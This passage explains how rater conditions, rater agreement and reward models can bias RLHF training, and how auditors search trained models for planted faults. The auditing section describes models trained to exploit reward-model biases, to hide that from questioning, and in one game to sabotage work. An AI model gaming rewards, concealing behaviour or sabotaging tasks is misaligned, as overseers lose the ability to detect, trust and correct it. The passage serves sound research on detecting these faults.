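Raters' working conditions could also change their standards. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained psychological strain leads raters to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. The strain might come from distressing prompts in the preference work, or from earlier work labelling violent or abusive material.

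Their algebra shows why a large workforce wouldn't remove the bias. If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing a validating answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ, however many raters there are. With f at 20 per cent and δ at 15 points, a validating answer that would have won half its comparisons wins 53 per cent of them, which gives it a reward lead of 0.12. Under the strong optimisation in the earlier sycophancy example (β = 10), that lead would multiply the odds of the validating answer by about 3.3.

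More raters would measure the shifted preference more precisely, but wouldn't correct the shift. If raters share an employer, a schedule and a type of material, even the gain in precision may be small. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, the design effect reduces 1,000 raters to the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

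The best test needs records that companies rarely share. The framework predicts that a rater's preference for validating answers will grow with exposure to distressing material, that preferences will drift during a session, and that raters under the same conditions will drift together. The hypothesis loses support if preferences stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes.

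Recording the conditions would make the effect far easier to detect. An auditor would need about 4,400 independent comparisons from each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 53 per cent in the pooled data. If the auditor can tell from the records which judgements came from strained raters, the rise to detect is from 50 to 65 per cent, and about 170 comparisons from each group would be enough.

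Outsiders can only test whether a finished model shows the predicted result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. Three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 would answer each prompt five times. Software would then measure features such as how early validation appears and how much of it there is relative to practical advice. The versions would count as different only if the gap between distress-related and neutral prompts varied by more than 0.3 standard deviations and the variation remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

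Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't yet tried the framework on real data, and they describe the pilot only as a check of the measurements. The pilot can't test the framework's proposed cause. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training, so a warmer tone after that stage wouldn't show that human raters were under strain. The comparison case is also weak, since it assumes that ordinary training makes a model warmer by the same amount on every topic, when any sensible developer would want more warmth in a reply about a death than in one about a train timetable.

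Most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who rank chatbot answers. To investigate without deliberately distressing anyone, a developer could place the same anchor comparisons after routine batches and after the difficult batches that raters already handle.

### What agreement can show

Many projects instead judge raters by whether they agree. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked agreement on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset in which several people compare the same two answers. Each person records which answer is better and how strongly they prefer it, from 1 to 3. The researchers set aside one person's judgement, kept the case only if at least two others remained and all of them chose the same answer, and then checked whether the first person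 had chosen it too.

| Average strength of the other judgements | Judgements checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger preferences were more reproducible. The weakest and strongest groups differed by 3.65 points (95 per cent interval about 3.0 to 4.3), and a larger part of the dataset gave a similar result. A developer could use the procedure to find a rater who often disagrees with a firm consensus.

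The check leaves out cases where the other raters disagree, so the high rates don't mean that people nearly always agree about chatbot answers. Even so, perfect agreement in 3,929 judgements is surprising when InstructGPT's contractors agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. Somebody may have removed outlying judgements before the dataset's release, in which case the check partly measures the effect of that filter. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the check shows how much noise the judgements contain.

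Agreement can even rise because raters have become biased. Suppose two answers are equally good but one flatters the user. If raters choose between them at random, two raters will agree half the time. If all raters then start choosing the flattering answer 70 per cent of the time, two of them will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A manager who tracks only agreement would conclude that the raters had improved.

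If the same raters judge a reward model's training data and its held-out test data, both sets will contain the same bias, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, so the test won't reveal it. To find out whether the raters are right, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on their shared standard, such as a fact-check.

### Changing one attribute of an answer

A developer can test what a reward model rewards by changing only one attribute of an answer, such as its length, and comparing the rewards before and after. Long answers may also contain more facts than short ones, so comparing the average rewards of the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of length. A language model can rewrite each answer to change the attribute, but it may change more than the developer asked for.

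Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used film reviews to show that a rewrite can change more than the attribute being tested. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began. One review opened with "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o dropped the first two words so that it began with a consonant, but also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

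Their remedy is to rewrite the answer twice. The second rewrite restores the original attribute, and the estimated effect is

R(y″) − R(y′),

where y′ is the rewrite without the attribute, y″ is the rewrite that restores it, and R is the reward. Both versions now have correct spelling. In the example, each scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero, as it should be. Across the whole experiment, the double rewrite kept giving an effect near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the other two methods became steadily more misleading. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about 60 dollars.

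The correction works if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and those changes don't alter the effect of the attribute being tested. The first condition may not hold for length, because lengthening an answer means adding something, perhaps a new claim, while shortening one means leaving something out. Someone should therefore read a sample of the rewrites.

For several public reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewrites than with simple averages, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of the simpler method. But a reward model that doesn't reward length itself can still make a chatbot wordier. The covariance theorem depends only on which answers score highly, so if long answers score higher because they usually contain more facts, RLHF will still favour them. The ordinary correlation between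 length and reward is therefore the better guide to how the chatbot will change, though the rewriting test helps a developer decide what to fix.

### Comparing reward models with people

A rewriting test on the reward model alone can't show whether an unwanted preference came from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared how people and models judged the same rewritten pairs. The study used double rewrites to produce 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. The models included four reward models trained on the same preference data and three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

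The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The reward models conflicted with it in only about 15 per cent of cases for lists, but in more than 50 per cent for jargon and for vagueness. In part of their training data, the answer with jargon won 54.4 per cent of comparisons in which only one answer contained jargon. Training may have amplified this slight advantage into a strong preference, as has happened with length in other reward models.

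However, a conflict rate of 39.4 per cent overstates the models' errors. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer, a majority of three randomly chosen people will still pick the other about 22 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model would often conflict with the vote. The judges also hadn't produced the training data, so a developer should show the rewritten pairs to its own raters. If those raters like jargon too, the reward model has probably learned their criterion. Otherwise, the fault more likely lies in the mix of training examples or the reward model itself.

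Correcting one bias in a reward model can create another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models compare a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one, which was either concise or padded. An older model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded. The padded versions came from a single rewrite, so other changes in the text may explain part of this result. All five models also preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers with an expression of doubt.

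Tests like these cover only the attributes that someone thought to change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices, then tests them with rewritten answers. It identified six possible biases from 50 pairs, including biases toward prestigious language and toward uncertainty expressed in numbers. With so few pairs, it could easily have missed a bias that appears only on certain topics.

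Some of a reward model's tastes may come from its base model rather than from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences but from different base models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". The same broad difference appeared across ten public reward models. So a developer who changes the base model and the raters at once can't attribute a new taste to the raters.

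### Searching a trained model for planted biases

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a fault in a trained model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an "auditing game" in 2025. They trained a language model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all of them succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

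Direct questions are a weak test of a model that has learned to conceal something. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3. It exploited even the five biases that they had left out of the later training. It often explained the biases when questioned before it was trained to conceal them, but almost never did afterwards. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of an assistant's odd behaviour had revealed the biases in 11.4 per cent of attempts in the original game, but this technique failed almost completely on the replica.

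The researchers had more success with a sparse autoencoder applied to the model's internal activity. One feature was active when the model exploited several unrelated biases, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. They didn't run a new game, so it is unclear whether a team that didn't know the answer would have recognised what the feature meant.

Kocher and colleagues compared the replica with the model from before this training. For each possible next token v after a text x, they calculated

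Δ(v, x) = ℓ_after(v, x) − ℓ_before(v, x),

where ℓ is the score that a model gives the token before it converts scores into probabilities. They did this across ordinary web text and listed the tokens whose scores rose most often. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in one of the biases, and it pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. The method doesn't need access to the model's internal activity, only to these scores for both versions.

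An auditor can tell from the list where to look but not what is wrong. Seeing "Kotlin" on it, for example, isn't enough to tell that the model avoids a particular feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases when they matched tokens to them. Drift caused by reviewers may also be harder to find this way, since a growing tendency to agree with users needn't involve unusual words.

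AI agents can do some of the searching. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the original model, search data and use interpretability tools solved the game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested another agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. It had ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which happened 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat. The best tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the rate to 58 per cent.

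Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The best tools helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all after the stronger form of concealment training. Reviewers influence a model through demonstrations and preferences, which don't include a description of the reviewers' criteria, so the results on demonstration-trained models are probably the better guide. But reviewer-induced drift should be easier to find in one way, because a model that has only picked up a habit hasn't been trained to hide it.

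An audit also needs to include models without the fault, because an auditor who expects a problem may find one anywhere. In a blind game that Anthropic ran, a human auditor working with an AI agent examined three models trained to sabotage work and two normal ones. The auditor had to predict which models were trained to sabotage, so accusing a normal one would count as a mistake. The sabotaging models did not try to hide, so the game tested only whether an audit works in basic cases.

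A more direct approach is to use a model's internal activity to estimate what it has learned about its feedback. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write positive film reviews, with rewards based on a published list of words rated for how positive they are. They then used a probe to estimate the feedback implied by the model's activity and compared this estimate with the actual reward. They could make this comparison because they knew the reward exactly. A company that suspects its reviewers of applying an unwritten standard lacks that information, so it also needs the rejection log and the anchors.

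### A combined audit

A developer can combine these methods to find out whether a change in a chatbot came from the reviewers' criterion, the contributors or the optimisation. Suppose the chatbot used to give long answers to 50 per cent of prompts and now gives them to 77 per cent. The developer has kept last year's submissions, review decisions, training settings and base model.

| Check | If the criterion changed | If contributors changed | If the optimisation changed |
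|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the same anchor items | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Share of long submissions before review | Stays the same at first | Changes | Stays the same |
| Model trained on old data with new settings | Matches the old model | Matches the old model | Differs from the old model |

Suppose reviewers used to accept 62 per cent of both long and short anchors. They now accept 71 per cent of the long ones and still accept 62 per cent of the short ones. Over the same period, the share of long answers among contributors' submissions has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. If ordinary submissions pass at the same rates as the anchors, the reviewers' change alone would raise the long share of the accepted data from 50 to 53 per cent. The contributors' change alone would raise it to 60 per cent, and both together would raise it to 63 per cent.

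To measure the effect of the optimisation, the developer trains four models from the same base. In this example, the new settings double the odds of a long answer:

| Share of long answers | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 50% | 67% |
| New data | 63% | 77% |

In this example, the new settings matter more than the new data, so replacing the reviewers would leave most of the problem in place. Real results would be less clear. Because training runs differ by chance, the developer would need several for each combination and might have to use smaller models to limit the cost. With preference data, the developer would check whether the pairs of outputs had changed, as well as whether the raters had, and would show a fixed set of rewritten pairs to the raters and to the old and new reward models.

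Changes in the reviewers' criterion are also hard to separate completely from changes among contributors, because contributors adapt to what reviewers accept. If anchor results changed in March and submissions began to lengthen in April, the reviewers may have caused both changes. Tracking individual contributors helps show whether people changed how they write or different people are now doing the work. The developer can also compare experienced contributors with newcomers who have read the same guideline but haven't yet had anything rejected. If only the experienced contributors write long answers, they probably learned to do so from the reviewers.

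These comparisons don't show whether the longer answers are worse. To find out, the developer needs a measure closer to the intended goal, such as a fact-check by experts with enough time, or a test of whether users can complete their task with the answer. If the longer answers are more accurate and more useful, the reviewers are applying a better standard than the written one, and the developer should change the guideline instead of correcting the reviewers.
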